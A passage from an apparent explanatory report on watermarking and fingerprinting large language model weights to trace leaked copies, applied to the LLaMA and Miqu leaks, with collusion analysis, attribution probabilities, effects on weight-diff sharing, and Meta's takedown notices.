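The developer's choice of ordering carries the identifier. For each layer, the developer draws 256 random orderings and numbers them from 0 to 255, so applying ordering 37 writes the one-byte value 37 into that layer. The 7B model has 32 layers with two bytes in each, so it can hold 64 bytes by reordering alone and 160 bytes when the developer combines all three kinds of change. Two bytes can number 65,536 recipients. The rest are spare, so the developer can lose many of them and still identify the copy.

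To read the mark, the developer applies each of the 256 orderings to the original weights and checks which result is closest to the leaked file. Suppose four original weights are 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. One ordering turns them into −0.4, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and another into 0.6, 0.1, 0.9, −0.4. The leaked copy, after coarse rounding, contains −0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.0. None of these numbers match exactly, but the sum of squared differences is 0.04 for the first ordering and 2.34 for the second, so the first is clearly the better match.

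Marking was fast on two ordinary server processors. For the 7B model, reordering took 3.5 seconds, rescaling 2.7 and rotating 7.4. For a 70B model, about the size of Miqu, they took 37.1, 17.5 and 106 seconds, or less than three minutes in total. At that speed, a developer could mark a 70B model for a hundred customers in about four and a half hours, not counting the time to copy the files.

A fast reading of the mark compares only 100 rows of each table and takes between 6 and 110 seconds, depending on the model and the kind of change. A full reading takes around 20 minutes. The results table gives the percentage of bytes each reading recovered from 7B models after the team added random noise to the weights or rounded them to 3 bits.

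| Change that carries the mark | After random noise | After rounding to 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 51.4 fast, 99.6 full | 72.0 fast, 100 full |
| Rotating | 100 fast | 100 fast |
| Rescaling | 100 fast | 98.1 fast, 100 full |
| All three | 60.8 fast, 99.8 full | 70.0 fast, 99.4 full |

The fast version recovered every byte after the team set half the weights to zero (pruning), and again after they fine-tuned the model, though they fine-tuned only one marked copy. Even the worst figure in the table is more than enough to make a coincidence very unlikely. A wrong guess matches a given byte only once in 256 tries, so the odds of getting eight matches out of 64 by chance are about one in a hundred million.

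The marked copies behaved slightly differently from the original, because rescaling weights stored with limited precision introduces small rounding errors. With all three changes, the model's top choice for the next word differed from the original's 1.77 per cent of the time.

The scheme's main weakness is that a recipient who knows the method can overwrite the mark without degrading the model. The owner could then still recognise the model but could not identify the leaker. Fernandez and colleagues argued that combining several kinds of change would make removal and collusion harder, but they did not test resistance to either.

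The paper does not describe any use of the scheme on a model that Meta distributed. Fernandez later included the paper as a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). The thesis mentions an older use of the same idea in cinemas, where a watermark in the film can show the theatre, and even the seat and time, of an illegal recording.

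### Writing a key into the vocabulary table

Later researchers tried to fix this weakness with a secret key, so that knowing the method would not be enough to erase the mark. In *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), Guo, Zhu and colleagues at Lenovo hid the mark in the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each piece of text in the model's vocabulary. They picked 50 rows at random for each user and changed 5 to 20 numbers in each row.

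The developer computes a small table from the embedding rows and the model's first attention layer, then solves a set of equations to find the new numbers. The equations require that each marked row, read in a secret order that serves as the user's key, gives zero when multiplied by the table. Reordering or rescaling the model changes both sides of the multiplication together, so the equations still hold once the developer lines up the leaked table's columns with the original's.

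In practice the result is only close to zero, especially after someone has altered the model. The developer therefore tries the user's key and many random orders on each marked row. A row counts as a match if the key's result is closer to zero than those of, say, 80 per cent of the random orders. A wrong key would match about 10 of the 50 rows by luck, so Guo and colleagues suggest naming a user only if at least 30 rows match. They calculated that with 100,000 users, the chance of any wrong user reaching 30 would be 0.007 per cent. This assumes that rows match independently, which they did not check.

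The experiments covered three models with between 2 and 8 billion weights. The mark survived compression to 8 bits in every case and to 4 bits in all but one, where detection on the smallest model, Gemma-2B, fell to 84 per cent. Fine-tuning did more damage. With the version of the scheme meant for many users, Llama 3 still had between 82 and 100 per cent of its rows in the top fifth after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples. In one test on Gemma-2B, the figure was 64 per cent (32 rows out of 50) after only 10,000 examples, barely above the threshold.

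Recipients who compare their copies could look for the rows that differ. To hide the marked rows, Guo and colleagues added noise to the unmarked ones. They averaged the weights of up to eight users' copies, and with the best settings for Llama 3 they could still detect all eight. Other settings did worse, and the team acknowledged that the scheme can withstand only a limited number of colluders.

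*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) rated Guo and colleagues' scheme as neither robust against attacks nor harmless to the model. Guo and colleagues' own measurements suggest that it is harmless, since Llama 3's average score across ten benchmarks moved by no more than half a point. Both teams were promoting their own schemes, and Guo and colleagues were also doing so when they criticized the 2023 scheme for giving up the user's identity too easily.

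Dai and colleagues stored one binary digit in each of a set of facts that a model already gets right, such as which country Paris is the capital of. For each fact, they nudged the model's internal representation of the subject ("Paris") towards one of two secret directions without changing the answer. Someone who fine-tunes the model will usually want it to keep answering such questions correctly, and so will tend to keep the digits too. With access to the weights, the researchers misread an average of 0.95 per cent of the digits across fine-tuning, distillation (training a new model to imitate the old one), quantisation and merging. They designed this as an ownership mark for publicly released models, but the digits could in principle encode a recipient's number instead.

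### PPMoE: a codeword for each licensee

The most developed scheme of this kind is PPMoE, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026. It works only on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. In the models Liu and colleagues tested, the router picks 6 or 8 experts out of 64 or 128.

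Each licensee gets a codeword. In the standard setting, a codeword has 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols, which allows about 4.3 billion codewords. The developer trains a small set of weight adjustments (an adapter) for each combination of position and symbol, 64 in total. To make a licensee's copy, the developer selects the 16 adapters that match the licensee's codeword and adds them to the weights. The 64 adapters have to be trained only once, which took 1.3 hours for one model and 2.1 hours for another on a single graphics processor. After that, making a new copy took 0.6 or 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer.

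The adapters have no obvious effect until someone enters a secret trigger phrase. Each position in the codeword has its own phrase. When a prompt opens with that phrase, the adapter pushes the router to pick a particular expert that it would rarely choose otherwise, and the choice of expert identifies the symbol. Because 16 adapters combined in one model can interfere with one another, the team trained them together in random combinations. Without this step, they could read the full codeword in only 25 of 50 copies.

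A developer who has the leaked weights can read the codeword in two ways. It can enter the trigger phrases and watch the router, or it can subtract its secret original from the leaked weights and work out which adapters account for the difference. In unaltered copies, an adapter that was present scored above 0.9998 and an absent one about 0.0001. Both methods identified every licensee correctly on all five models, with as many as 10,000 licensees.

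The third way is to question a running model without seeing its weights. Using only the text of the answers to 128 questions per copy, the team read at least 98.8 per cent of the symbols correctly in every test. A single wrong symbol spoils a codeword, so the more useful result is that they recovered 234 of 240 codewords in full. When the service also revealed the probabilities behind its answers, they recovered 239. They found no marks in the unmarked models they checked.

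The mark was more durable in the adapters than in the router's behaviour. After the team removed the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, the router gave the right symbol only 69 to 77 per cent of the time, but the developer could still read every codeword from the weights. Two common methods of compressing the weights to 2 bits made the models useless but left the codeword readable in the weights. A third method, which also rotates the weights, destroyed most of the mark at 2 bits, but it also made the models useless. The mark survived the reordering and rescaling that defeat the 2023 scheme, because the developer can align the tables with its original copy before comparing them.

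The fine-tuning test is less reassuring because the team trained the marked models for only 300 steps, on two texts at a time, which is far less training than the 100,000 examples Guo and colleagues used. In another test, an attacker who understood the method but had to guess the trigger phrases failed. Nobody has tested whether the marks survive the kind of long retraining that Mistral gave Llama 2.

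On average, the marked models kept 96.9 per cent of the originals' accuracy across four tests, but the loss was uneven. One model's score fell from 45.7 to 38.3 per cent on a reading test, and another's fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent on a programming test. A company selling its model to businesses would probably want to know in advance which customers' tasks would suffer.

### How many colluders PPMoE can name

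PPMoE has the most thorough collusion tests of these schemes. When several licensees average their weights, they also average their adapters. If two of three colluders have symbol A at some position and the third has symbol B, the developer will see A at about two-thirds strength and B at one-third. The developer then looks for three licensees whose codewords would produce the strengths measured at each position.

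The difficulty is that two different groups can produce the same fractions. To name every member of a group of c colluders among n licensees, the developer needs at least as many possible readings as there are possible groups. With k positions and q symbols, this means

C(n, c) ≤ C(c + q − 1, q − 1)ᵏ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10,000 licensees there are about 50 million possible pairs. A codeword of 8 positions and 4 symbols allows 10⁸, or 100 million, different readings for a pair. The condition therefore holds, but not by much, and many pairs will share a reading just by chance. In the experiments this code could not reliably identify even two colluders among 10,000. The standard 16-position code allows 10¹⁶ readings for a pair, and it correctly identified groups of up to five among 10,000 licensees, up to eight among 1,000 and up to twenty among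 100.

Liu and colleagues also reported that larger codes could identify at least one colluder in groups of up to 100, but that test had only 100 licensees, so any name would be correct if all of them colluded. The largest code could identify groups of 20 among 10,000 licensees, far more than a developer with a few early customers would need. When the evidence fits more than one group, the developer names nobody, which protects innocent licensees but lets some leakers escape.

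These results depend on the colluders simply averaging their copies and on the developer having the weights. The team did not test colluders who combined different layers from different copies.

### Marks that a developer reads by asking questions

Another line of research starts from the assumption that the developer will never see the leaked file, only a service that runs it.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, taught a model secret pairs of prompts and answers, with prompts that look like ordinary English sentences. To choose each answer, they listed the model's possible next words in order of probability, skipped the words that together made up the top 80 per cent, and picked one of the next three. The chosen word is unusual enough to act as a signature but sensible enough not to damage the model. The team planted 24,576 pairs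 in an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 without much loss of performance, whereas an earlier method that paired English prompts with random words noticeably harmed the model after 256 pairs.

With so many pairs, a developer can tell recipients apart by putting each pair in a random selection of copies, about a quarter of them in the experiment by Nasery and colleagues. When a suspicious service gives one of the secret answers, every recipient whose copy contains that pair gets a point, and the recipient with the most points is the likely source. The team simulated 2,048 copies and three colluders who ran their models side by side and tried to avoid suspicious answers. With more than 2,048 pairs in circulation, or about 500 per copy, the developer almost always caught at least one colluder.

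The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to 2ᴷ Kᴷ⁺¹, where K is the number of colluders, so going from three colluders to five multiplies it by about 770. Nasery and colleagues think this is acceptable because running K models to answer every question is expensive for the colluders. That is a fair point about a company selling a service, but it doesn't apply to people who average their copies once and post the result online, a case the team did not test.

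The team did test merging a marked model with an unmarked one, which few other studies have done. In an equal blend of the marked model and Llama 3.1's instruction-trained version, 61 per cent of 1,024 pairs still worked, whether the team used plain averaging or SLERP, the method behind Midnight-Miqu. When the marked model made up only a fifth of the blend, about 10 per cent still worked. Both models were close relatives from the same family, and merging less similar models might do more damage.

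Adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that most companies put at the start of every conversation, cut the success rate from 99 to 55 per cent. The team raised it back to 98.5 per cent by training the model with a range of system prompts.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) reported much worse results for secret pairs in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*. They used Nasery and colleagues' method to plant up to 1,024 pairs in three small models, then checked whether enough pairs survived to identify the model. On the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the method failed every time after fine-tuning and after pruning, and succeeded in only one of five attempts after compression to 4 bits.

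This is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which more than 60 per cent of 8,192 pairs survived fine-tuning. Part of the difference is that Nasery and colleagues reported the share of pairs that still worked, while Gloaguen and colleagues reported whether the number passed a threshold. Differences between the models and the fine-tuning probably account for some of the rest. Together, the results suggest that secret pairs can survive fine-tuning under favourable conditions, but a developer shouldn't count on them.

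Gloaguen and colleagues proposed spreading the signal over a whole subject, and trained a model to favour certain words, chosen by a secret key, whenever it answers in French. A single answer contains little evidence of the pattern, but it becomes clear over 1,000 answers, which would cost about 20 cents at the prices they used. They detected it in all 25 ordinary situations they tried and in five more that they designed to defeat it, including fine-tuning on French conversations. The marking slightly lowered Llama 3.1's score on a French benchmark, from 0.64 to 0.63.

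A company that learned the secret subject could refuse to answer questions about it, although refusing all French would be noticeable. More importantly for tracing a leak, the mark identifies the model's owner rather than the recipient of a particular copy. A developer could presumably give each recipient a different key, but Gloaguen and colleagues did not try this or examine what would happen if recipients averaged their copies.

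### Operations that the tests missed

The compression tests come closest to what happened to Miqu. The smallest file that miqudev posted uses about 3 bits per weight. Fernandez and colleagues rounded to 3 bits with one evenly spaced scale for a whole range of weights, which is cruder than llama.cpp's block-by-block rounding. A mark that survived their test would very likely have survived the leak. Nexesenex made versions at less than 2 bits per weight, and no one has tested a mark at that level of compression on a model that still worked.

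None of the teams converted a compressed model back to 16 bits and then kept altering it, as Miqu's users did. The conversion alone should not damage a mark further, because it rearranges the tables in the same way for every copy and a developer who knew the format could reverse it.

Merging is a bigger gap in the experiments. Of the schemes designed to tell recipients apart, only Nasery and colleagues' has results for merging with an unmarked model. Liu and colleagues studied a different problem, averaging copies that all carried codewords.

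The 2023 scheme has a different problem with merging. If a developer shuffles the units in a copy, the unit in position 500 no longer does the same job as the unit in position 500 of a related model. Averaging the two models would combine unrelated units and probably produce nonsense. A customer who tried it would notice that something was wrong, and so might anyone who used an adapter made for the unshuffled version. Midnight-Miqu worked well even though its maker blended Miqu's middle layers with another model's, which suggests that Mistral had not shuffled the units in those layers.

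No team tested stacking. A mark that stores separate bytes in every layer should survive it, provided the developer can work out where each layer came from. Guo and colleagues' mark is more exposed because it is entirely in the embedding table. A merged model may take that table from the other parent, which would remove the mark even if the model kept all of the leaked model's layers.

The tests also covered only one kind of damage at a time, apart from a few combinations. Nasery and colleagues left fine-tuning combined with collusion for future work. Miqu's descendants went through several changes in a row, and small losses at each step could add up. The results are less certain for large models, because the team behind the 2023 scheme timed it on a 70B model but ran their robustness tests mainly on 7B, and the largest model used to test PPMoE had about 30 billion weights.

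These gaps matter much less for the file that first appeared online in each leak, which no other user had yet merged or retrained.

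## Calculating what a marked copy would have added

If Meta and Mistral had put a different mark in every recipient's copy and could read it from the first file that appeared online, the benefit would have depended on how much they could already work out about who leaked the weights. Meta could already work out a good deal, because the leaker's download link was in the torrent.

### LLaMA with and without the link

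The LLaMA leaker could have removed the link, and Meta could have marked each applicant's weights. The table shows what Meta could have learned with neither change, either one, or both.

| | Unmarked weights | Marked weights |
|---|---|---|
| Link left in the torrent | One application, found through the link | The same application, found twice |
| Link removed | A list of everyone who had downloaded the model by then | One application, unless the leaker had erased the mark |

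The leaked LLaMA weights were almost certainly unmarked and had the link left in, and a mark would have led Meta to the same application as the link did.

A mark would have had some value as a check on the link. If a leaker had framed another applicant by pasting in that person's link, Meta would have noticed that the link and the mark didn't match. But this check works only if the leaker downloaded the weights with their own link. Someone who had stolen a link would probably have used it for the download too, so Meta's server would have sent them the victim's marked copy, and both the link and the mark would have identified the victim.

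A mark could also have shown whether more than one recipient leaked the model. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face within days of the torrent. Those copies probably came from the torrent, but another approved researcher could have uploaded one, and there is no way to tell because the files are identical.

If the leaker had removed the link, Meta would have had only its download records. The leak came so soon after the first emails that Meta could have limited its search to people who fetched all four models in about a day. That might have left 50 names or 500, since Meta did not publish how many people it had approved by then. This is the only situation in which a mark would have given Meta a name it could not get from the link.

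Someone sharing the weights could easily have left out the link by accident. The link was in the download script, which saved the weights to a folder the user chose. In one edited copy of Meta's script, that folder is inside the one where the user runs the script, so a person who shared only the inner folder would have omitted the link.

A mark would therefore have been useful against a tidier leaker, but less useful against one who cleaned the package on purpose, because that person is also more likely to think of cleaning the weights. In March 2023 Fernandez and colleagues had not yet published their reordering method, so a leaker would probably not have thought of reordering the model again to erase the mark, though a leaker today could look the method up.

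### The chance of a false match

This calculation assumes that the leaker did remove the link and that Meta had approved 10,000 people, which is probably too many. OPT-175B, Meta's previous large gated model, drew more than 4,500 requests in its first three months, and Meta approved 668 of the individuals and institutions that applied (Meta, 2022). A high number makes this a stricter test of the mark, because each extra recipient is another person Meta could wrongly accuse.

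The largest LLaMA model has 80 layers, as does Miqu. The reordering mark stores two bytes in each layer, so it would hold 160 bytes. Suppose the leaked copy is so damaged that Meta can recover only 80 of them, which is about as bad as the worst result Fernandez and colleagues reported.

They give a formula for the chance that an unrelated model would match at least one recipient's identifier this well:

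p = 1 − (1 − I)ᴺ

N is the number of recipients. I is the chance that one particular identifier agrees with the recovered message in at least 80 of 160 places by luck. (The paper writes I as an incomplete beta function, which gives the same number.) A random byte agrees with a given byte once in 256 tries. The calculation for exactly 80 agreements has three parts:

- There are about 9.2 × 10⁴⁶ ways to choose which 80 of the 160 places agree.
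- The chance that all 80 of those places agree is 1/256 multiplied by itself 80 times, or about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁹³.
- The chance that the other 80 places all disagree is about 0.73.

Multiplying these gives about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴⁶, and the chance of more than 80 agreements adds almost nothing. With 10,000 recipients, p is about 10,000 times larger, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴². If Meta had given a copy to every person on Earth, p would still be about 10⁻¹³⁶.

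Meta could have traced the copy even if far more of the mark had been lost. If only 11 of the 160 bytes matched, the chance of a false match among 10,000 recipients would still be below one in a million.

The formula assumes that Meta chose the identifiers at random and that its records are correct. Clerical error is a much bigger risk than a chance match. If someone at Meta had pasted a column of email addresses one row out of place, every mark would still match an identifier but point to the wrong applicant. A developer that reads a mark should check its own records, for example by confirming that the accused applicant's link was used before the leak.

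### From the recipient to the person

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *EmbTracker* a scheme that gives each participant in a joint training project a differently marked model, and they say it can attribute a leaked model to "a specific culprit". They read the marks correctly almost every time, but a mark identifies only the participant who received the copy, and someone else may have leaked it.

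For LLaMA, there are at least four ways in which a marked copy could have reached 4chan:

- The approved researcher posted it.
- A colleague posted it, having found the files on a shared server or used a shared account.
- A thief took it by copying a laptop or breaking into an email account.
- The applicant gave a false name, so the form leads to nobody or to an innocent person.

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each explanation when new evidence arrives. It multiplies each explanation's earlier probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Here, the evidence is that the mark matches a particular application. The file is the same whoever posted it, so the mark would match equally well in all four cases. The multiplier is therefore the same for all four, and the match doesn't help distinguish between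 them.

The result then depends on how common each route is. Nobody has measured this, so these numbers are assumptions. Of 10,000 approved applications, 100 used a false name. Half of the other 9,900 researchers kept the files on a server that four colleagues could also use. Each researcher had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the model. People who applied under false names were 20 times as likely to leak it, since they had already gone to some trouble to hide. Thieves leaked one in 100,000 copies.

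The table shows the expected number of leaks by each route and the probability of each route once a mark has matched. In one version the colleagues are as likely to leak as the researchers, and in the other they are a tenth as likely because most never open the folder.

| Who posted the copy | Colleagues equally likely to leak | Colleagues a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| The named researcher | 0.99 leaks, 30% | 0.99 leaks, 67% |
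| A colleague | 1.98 leaks, 61% | 0.20 leaks, 13% |
| Someone using a false name | 0.20 leaks, 6% | 0.20 leaks, 13% |
| A thief | 0.10 leaks, 3% | 0.10 leaks, 7% |

Even with a perfectly read mark, the probability that the named researcher leaked the model is 30 per cent under one assumption and 67 per cent under the other. Reading more bytes would not change either number, but ordinary evidence could. If the server's records showed that no colleague had opened the files, the 30 per cent would rise to 77 per cent. Only the university could supply those records, and only if it were willing to check them.

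These doubts apply equally to the download link, which also traces back to an application form, so having both the link and the mark would not have reduced them. If Meta had marked the weights, everyone who used shawwn's script before Meta closed the link would have received a copy with the leaker's mark. A later upload by any of them would have pointed back to the same applicant.

An accused recipient could also claim that the developer had planted the mark, because the developer assigns the identifiers and can make another copy of any marked file. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on tracing copies of jointly trained models, notes that *FedTracker* and a similar scheme rely on a trusted party to assign the marks. Its method adds a cryptographic credential for each participant, which should make false accusations harder. The credential would not help if a colleague had used the participant's computer.

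### Miqu and the length of the customer list

Mistral could work from a list of customers, and the value of a mark would have depended on the length of that list. If each customer was equally likely to be the source, a mark would have added nothing if there was only one. With five customers, it would have raised the probability for the right one from 20 per cent to near certainty, and with 200, from 0.5 per cent to near certainty.

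Mensch's account fits either end of this range. If the list was short, a mark would have saved Mistral a few calls to customers and perhaps some embarrassment with those who had not leaked the model.

A mark is still useful with a short list of customers if nobody admits to the leak. Suppose Mistral asks five customers, and the real source would admit it half of the time. If all five deny it, each still has a 20 per cent chance of being the source, because they all gave the same answer. A mark would let Mistral press one customer to check its records. With 200 customers, denials are more likely, since each company could reasonably assume that another was to blame.

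Other clues would have shortened a long list. If 200 companies had received the model but only ten had received it as GGUF files, the format alone would have raised the probability that each of those ten was the source from 0.5 to 10 per cent. Mistral could not have relied on this, because the leaker may have made the GGUF files. A mark in the weights would not depend on who had converted them.

A mark would at most have shown Mistral which company to question, so if Mensch was right to blame an employee, Mistral already knew more than that.

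### What Miqu's merges suggest about the watermark

Miqu merged successfully with other Llama 2 models, which suggests that Mistral did not hide its watermark by reordering units, because a model with reordered units should not have merged well.

A layer with two units shows why. Unit 1 takes an input a, which the layer multiplies by 2. Unit 2 takes another input b, which the layer multiplies by −2. The output is 2a − 2b. Swapping the two units changes the file but not the output. In the average of the original and the swapped copy, each unit takes half of a plus half of b, and each output weight is the average of 2 and −2, which is 0. The merged layer outputs 0 for every input, even though both parents output 2a − 2b.

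Real merges avoid this because related models keep their units in the same order. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, explains that models with a similar starting point tend to end up in the same region, which is why averaging them can work. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei et al., 2025) uses the problem as a defence by changing a model's weights without changing what the model does. Merges that included the altered model performed much worse.

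Midnight-Miqu is the best test among Miqu's descendants. Its other parent, Midnight-Rose, is also related to Llama 2. According to Featherless' *Midnight-Rose-70B-v1.0* (2024), sophosympatheia built an earlier version of Midnight-Rose on Llama 2. In the released recipe for Midnight-Miqu, Midnight-Rose's share rises to half in the middle layers, and sophosympatheia also tried 80 per cent there and found the result fine. If Miqu had been shuffled, the merge should have produced nonsense at either setting.

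The other two marking operations that Fernandez and colleagues tested would probably have caused trouble too. Rescaling multiplies some weights by factors between 0.1 and 10, and those factors would no longer cancel out correctly once the scaled weights were averaged with unscaled ones. Rotating the tables that an attention head uses to compare words would misalign them with the other parent's.

wolfram's stacked models are a narrower test, because stacking leaves the inside of each layer alone. It does depend on one ordering that all the layers share, the order of the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Fernandez and colleagues list this as something a developer could shuffle, though they did not do so in their experiments. In wolfram's miquliz, Miqu's layers feed straight into those of another model and back again. If Mistral had shuffled the shared order, each model's layers would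 have received scrambled input from the other's.

These results suggest that Mistral's watermark, if it was in the weights, was either a small addition to certain weights or a trained response to secret questions, neither of which moves the units. *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trained mark can tolerate merging. The model is trained to suppress its usual answers to a secret set of questions, and this mark survived merging better than earlier methods that planted trigger phrases. Mistral could have afforded to fine-tune a copy for each customer if it had only a few.

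This is an inference, and several things could defeat it:

- **Mistral may have shuffled only the outer layers.** sophosympatheia's recipe takes about eight layers at each end entirely from Miqu. At two bytes per layer, those 16 layers could hold 32 bytes, enough to number any customer list.
- **Mistral may have moved only a few units.** A layer with 4,000 units has about 8 million possible pairs to swap, so one swap could identify a customer and a merge would hardly suffer.
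- **Someone may have undone the shuffling.** *Model Unmerging* (2025) points out that anyone with the original pretrained model can reverse the reordering that Wei and colleagues used, by finding the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Llama 2 was public, so a user could have done this with Miqu. 152334H, who made the version used in these merges, described correcting how the tables were laid out but did not mention reordering units.

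Another merge seems to be evidence for the opposite. alchemonaut made *BoreanGale-70B* by combining Miqu with a model called WinterGoddess, moving each of Miqu's weights towards the other model's value by no more than a set limit. The merged model worked with a limit of 0.001, but at 0.005 it wrote only lists of loosely related words.

A shuffled Miqu might behave like this, because WinterGoddess's values would amount to random noise. But the formula could also break a model whose units were in order. It moves each weight by nearly the same amount whether the two models differ there by a lot or a little, so the result does not lie on the line between them, where averaging usually works. Only about 55 per cent of the weights in the two models were within 0.01 of each other, but Mistral's long retraining could explain that as well as shuffling could. The successful merges with Midnight-Rose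 are stronger evidence, because they used large shares of both parent models.

Anyone with the files could settle most of this by matching each unit in Miqu to the unit it most resembles in the same layer of Llama 2. If every unit in a layer matches the one at the same position, Mistral did not reorder that layer. A few mismatched pairs might be a mark.

The test would not show whether the watermark differed between customers.

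### What marking would have cost LLaMA's users

Marking LLaMA would have taken little computing time. At the speeds that Fernandez and colleagues measured, reordering all four sizes takes about 67 seconds per applicant, or just under eight days for 10,000 applicants on one server. Storing a full set of files for every applicant would have required about 2.35 million gigabytes, so Meta would have done better to make each copy on request.

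The larger burden would have been on the researchers, who would no longer have had identical files. LLaMA's licence did not let them publish derived models in the ordinary way, so several teams published only the difference between their model and Meta's, which others could add to their own copies of LLaMA.

A Stanford team distributed Alpaca, a version of LLaMA it had trained to follow instructions, this way. tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* provides a file of differences for users to apply to Meta's weights. The code in *weight diff* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) subtracts each LLaMA weight from the matching Alpaca weight, and the user's computer adds the differences back.

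Vicuna, a popular chatbot made from LLaMA, was also first released as weight differences. According to FastChat, the software project that distributes it, the first version came out in this form on 30 March 2023 "to comply with the LLaMA model license". The April version did too, and the project began publishing complete weights only in June.

Both methods assume that everyone starts from the same file. Suppose that training changes two weights from 0.50 and −0.20 to 0.52 and −0.21, so the published differences are +0.02 and −0.01. A researcher whose marked copy has the two units swapped starts with −0.20 and 0.50. Adding the differences gives −0.18 and 0.49, but the correct values for that copy are −0.21 and 0.52, because each difference was added to the wrong weight. The differences are small, so the weights stay close to the original LLaMA's, and the result would probably run like a slightly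 damaged LLaMA that had never learned to follow instructions.

Alpaca's code has a check for corrupted files, but it would miss this mistake. It adds up all the weights and compares the total with 50,637.1836. Swapping units does not change the total. In the example, both the right and the wrong pair add up to 0.31. The code then asks the rebuilt model to list three technologies that make life easier. The user might notice something odd about the answer, but might blame Alpaca for it.

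OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, used a stricter method. It published the bit-by-bit differences between its model and LLaMA, so even a tiny change in the starting file would spoil the result. Its instructions told users to first compare the checksums of their LLaMA files with a published list, and to stop if they did not match. If Meta had marked each copy, this check would probably have failed for every approved researcher outside the team. The instructions mention problems users had on Windows but not official copies with different checksums, which is another sign that Meta sent everyone the same weights.

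A mark made of small additions to the weights would have done less harm. Alpaca's differences would still have been added to the right weights, producing Alpaca plus a faint mark, though OpenAssistant's method would have failed. Meta could also have told each researcher how to restore their copy's original order, but anyone who knew that could have erased the mark.

Shared checksum lists, such as llama.cpp's, would also have been useless, because a mismatch could mean either a broken download or an intact copy marked for a different recipient. Researchers could still have checked their files against Meta's own lists, but not against one another's.

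Marking would have caused a smaller problem for researchers comparing results. Reordering alone changed the model's top choice for the next word 0.2 per cent of the time, so two laboratories running the same test on marked copies would sometimes get different text. That is a nuisance in work that depends on exact replication.

The leak would have restored a common copy, because everyone who used the torrent would have had the same file, with the leaker's mark in it. The easiest way to share a derivative model would have been as differences from that file, which would not have matched the copies of researchers who had applied to Meta for access.

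## Takedown records and whether a name would have helped

Meta started asking websites to remove LLaMA within days of the torrent. As far as is known, Mistral never asked for Miqu's removal. Copies of both models were still on Hugging Face at least a year after they leaked.

### Meta's removal requests

The first known takedown request came about a week after the leak. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted a staff message about a user's LLaMA repository. According to the message, Meta had asked for the model's removal as an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Delangue warned people not to upload the weights, and the repository went offline. Vice attributed the message to GitHub, but the repository was probably on Hugging Face, since Delangue had little reason to post another company's staff messages.

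The next request went to GitHub on 20 March, eighteen days after the torrent appeared. OpSec Online, a contractor, sent it on Meta's behalf. GitHub published the notice (Meta, 2023), which lists only the address of Presser's download script, *llama-dl*. It repeats the odd phrase "improper/unauthorized use" from the message that Delangue posted, so both requests probably came from the same template.

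Presser's script contained no weights. It downloaded them from the copy that Presser had put on Cloudflare after Meta closed the leaker's link. The notice did not mention that copy or the torrent. OpSec also asked GitHub to take "appropriate actions" against the account holder, Presser, but did not mention the leaker.

Other GitHub users had made their own copies of the repository, known as forks. OpSec wrote that it had reviewed a representative number of them and believed that all or most infringed Meta's rights. Because there were more than 100, GitHub applied the notice to the whole group and disabled 403 repositories, including Presser's, each containing a copy of a short script. This was the biggest recorded takedown of the LLaMA leak.

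People were sharing LLaMA in other forms more than a week before OpSec wrote to GitHub. cedrickchee (2023) kept a running list in *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer*. On 9 March, cedrickchee added a torrent of weights converted for popular chat programs, along with instructions for running a 4-bit version on graphics cards with only 6 gigabytes of memory. Two days later, a new 4-bit torrent replaced an older one.

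Meta's own GitHub page also had links to the weights. One proposal there was to "save bandwidth" with a torrent, and Analytics India Magazine reported a second that linked to a torrent of an alternate set of weights.

Nobody could end the torrent with a takedown notice, because it had no central host. It still worked several days after the leak, and no public record gives a date when it stopped. A converted copy that Neko-Institute-of-Science posted as *LLaMA-7B-HF* was still on Hugging Face in November 2024, and its page linked to another torrent, dated 4 April 2023, with all four model sizes. It is not known whether Meta ever asked Hugging Face to remove that copy.

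### Mistral's "Might consider attribution"

Mistral's only known contact with the leaker's account was Mensch's edit request on the Miqu page, titled "Might consider attribution". The Decoder concluded at the time that Mistral had no plans to have the model removed. About four months later, a Hugging Face listing showed 106 comments on the request.

Mistral probably didn't make a private takedown request. All three of miqudev's files were still available in January 2025, and a site that had removed a LLaMA repository at Meta's request would probably have done the same for Mistral. Derivatives also stayed up. 152334H's 16-bit conversion was still on a commercial hosting service in June 2026, and one of wolfram's stacked models was on Hugging Face that August.

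Mistral has not explained why it left the files alone. One likely reason is that removal would have achieved little. When a user asked Hugging Face to take the model down, in the thread *Ethical issue(s)*, another user promised to upload it again and a third said they would share it by torrent. A takedown notice would also have drawn attention to the leak of a model that Mensch was describing as old, and the company already had better ones to sell.

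### What a US takedown notice must contain

GitHub and Hugging Face are American companies, so the relevant law is section 512 of the US copyright statute. It protects websites from paying damages for what their users upload if they promptly remove infringing material when the copyright owner notifies them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists six things a notice must contain, and Meta's notice to GitHub included all of them.

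| Required by 17 U.S.C. 512(c)(3) | Meta's notice to GitHub |
|---|---|
| Signature of the copyright owner or an authorised agent | Signed by OpSec Online for Meta |
| The copyrighted work | LLaMA, with a link to Meta's announcement |
| The infringing material and enough information to find it | The address of Presser's repository |
| Contact details for the sender | Given, though GitHub hid them in the published copy |
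| A statement of good-faith belief that neither the owner, its agent nor the law allows the use | Given |
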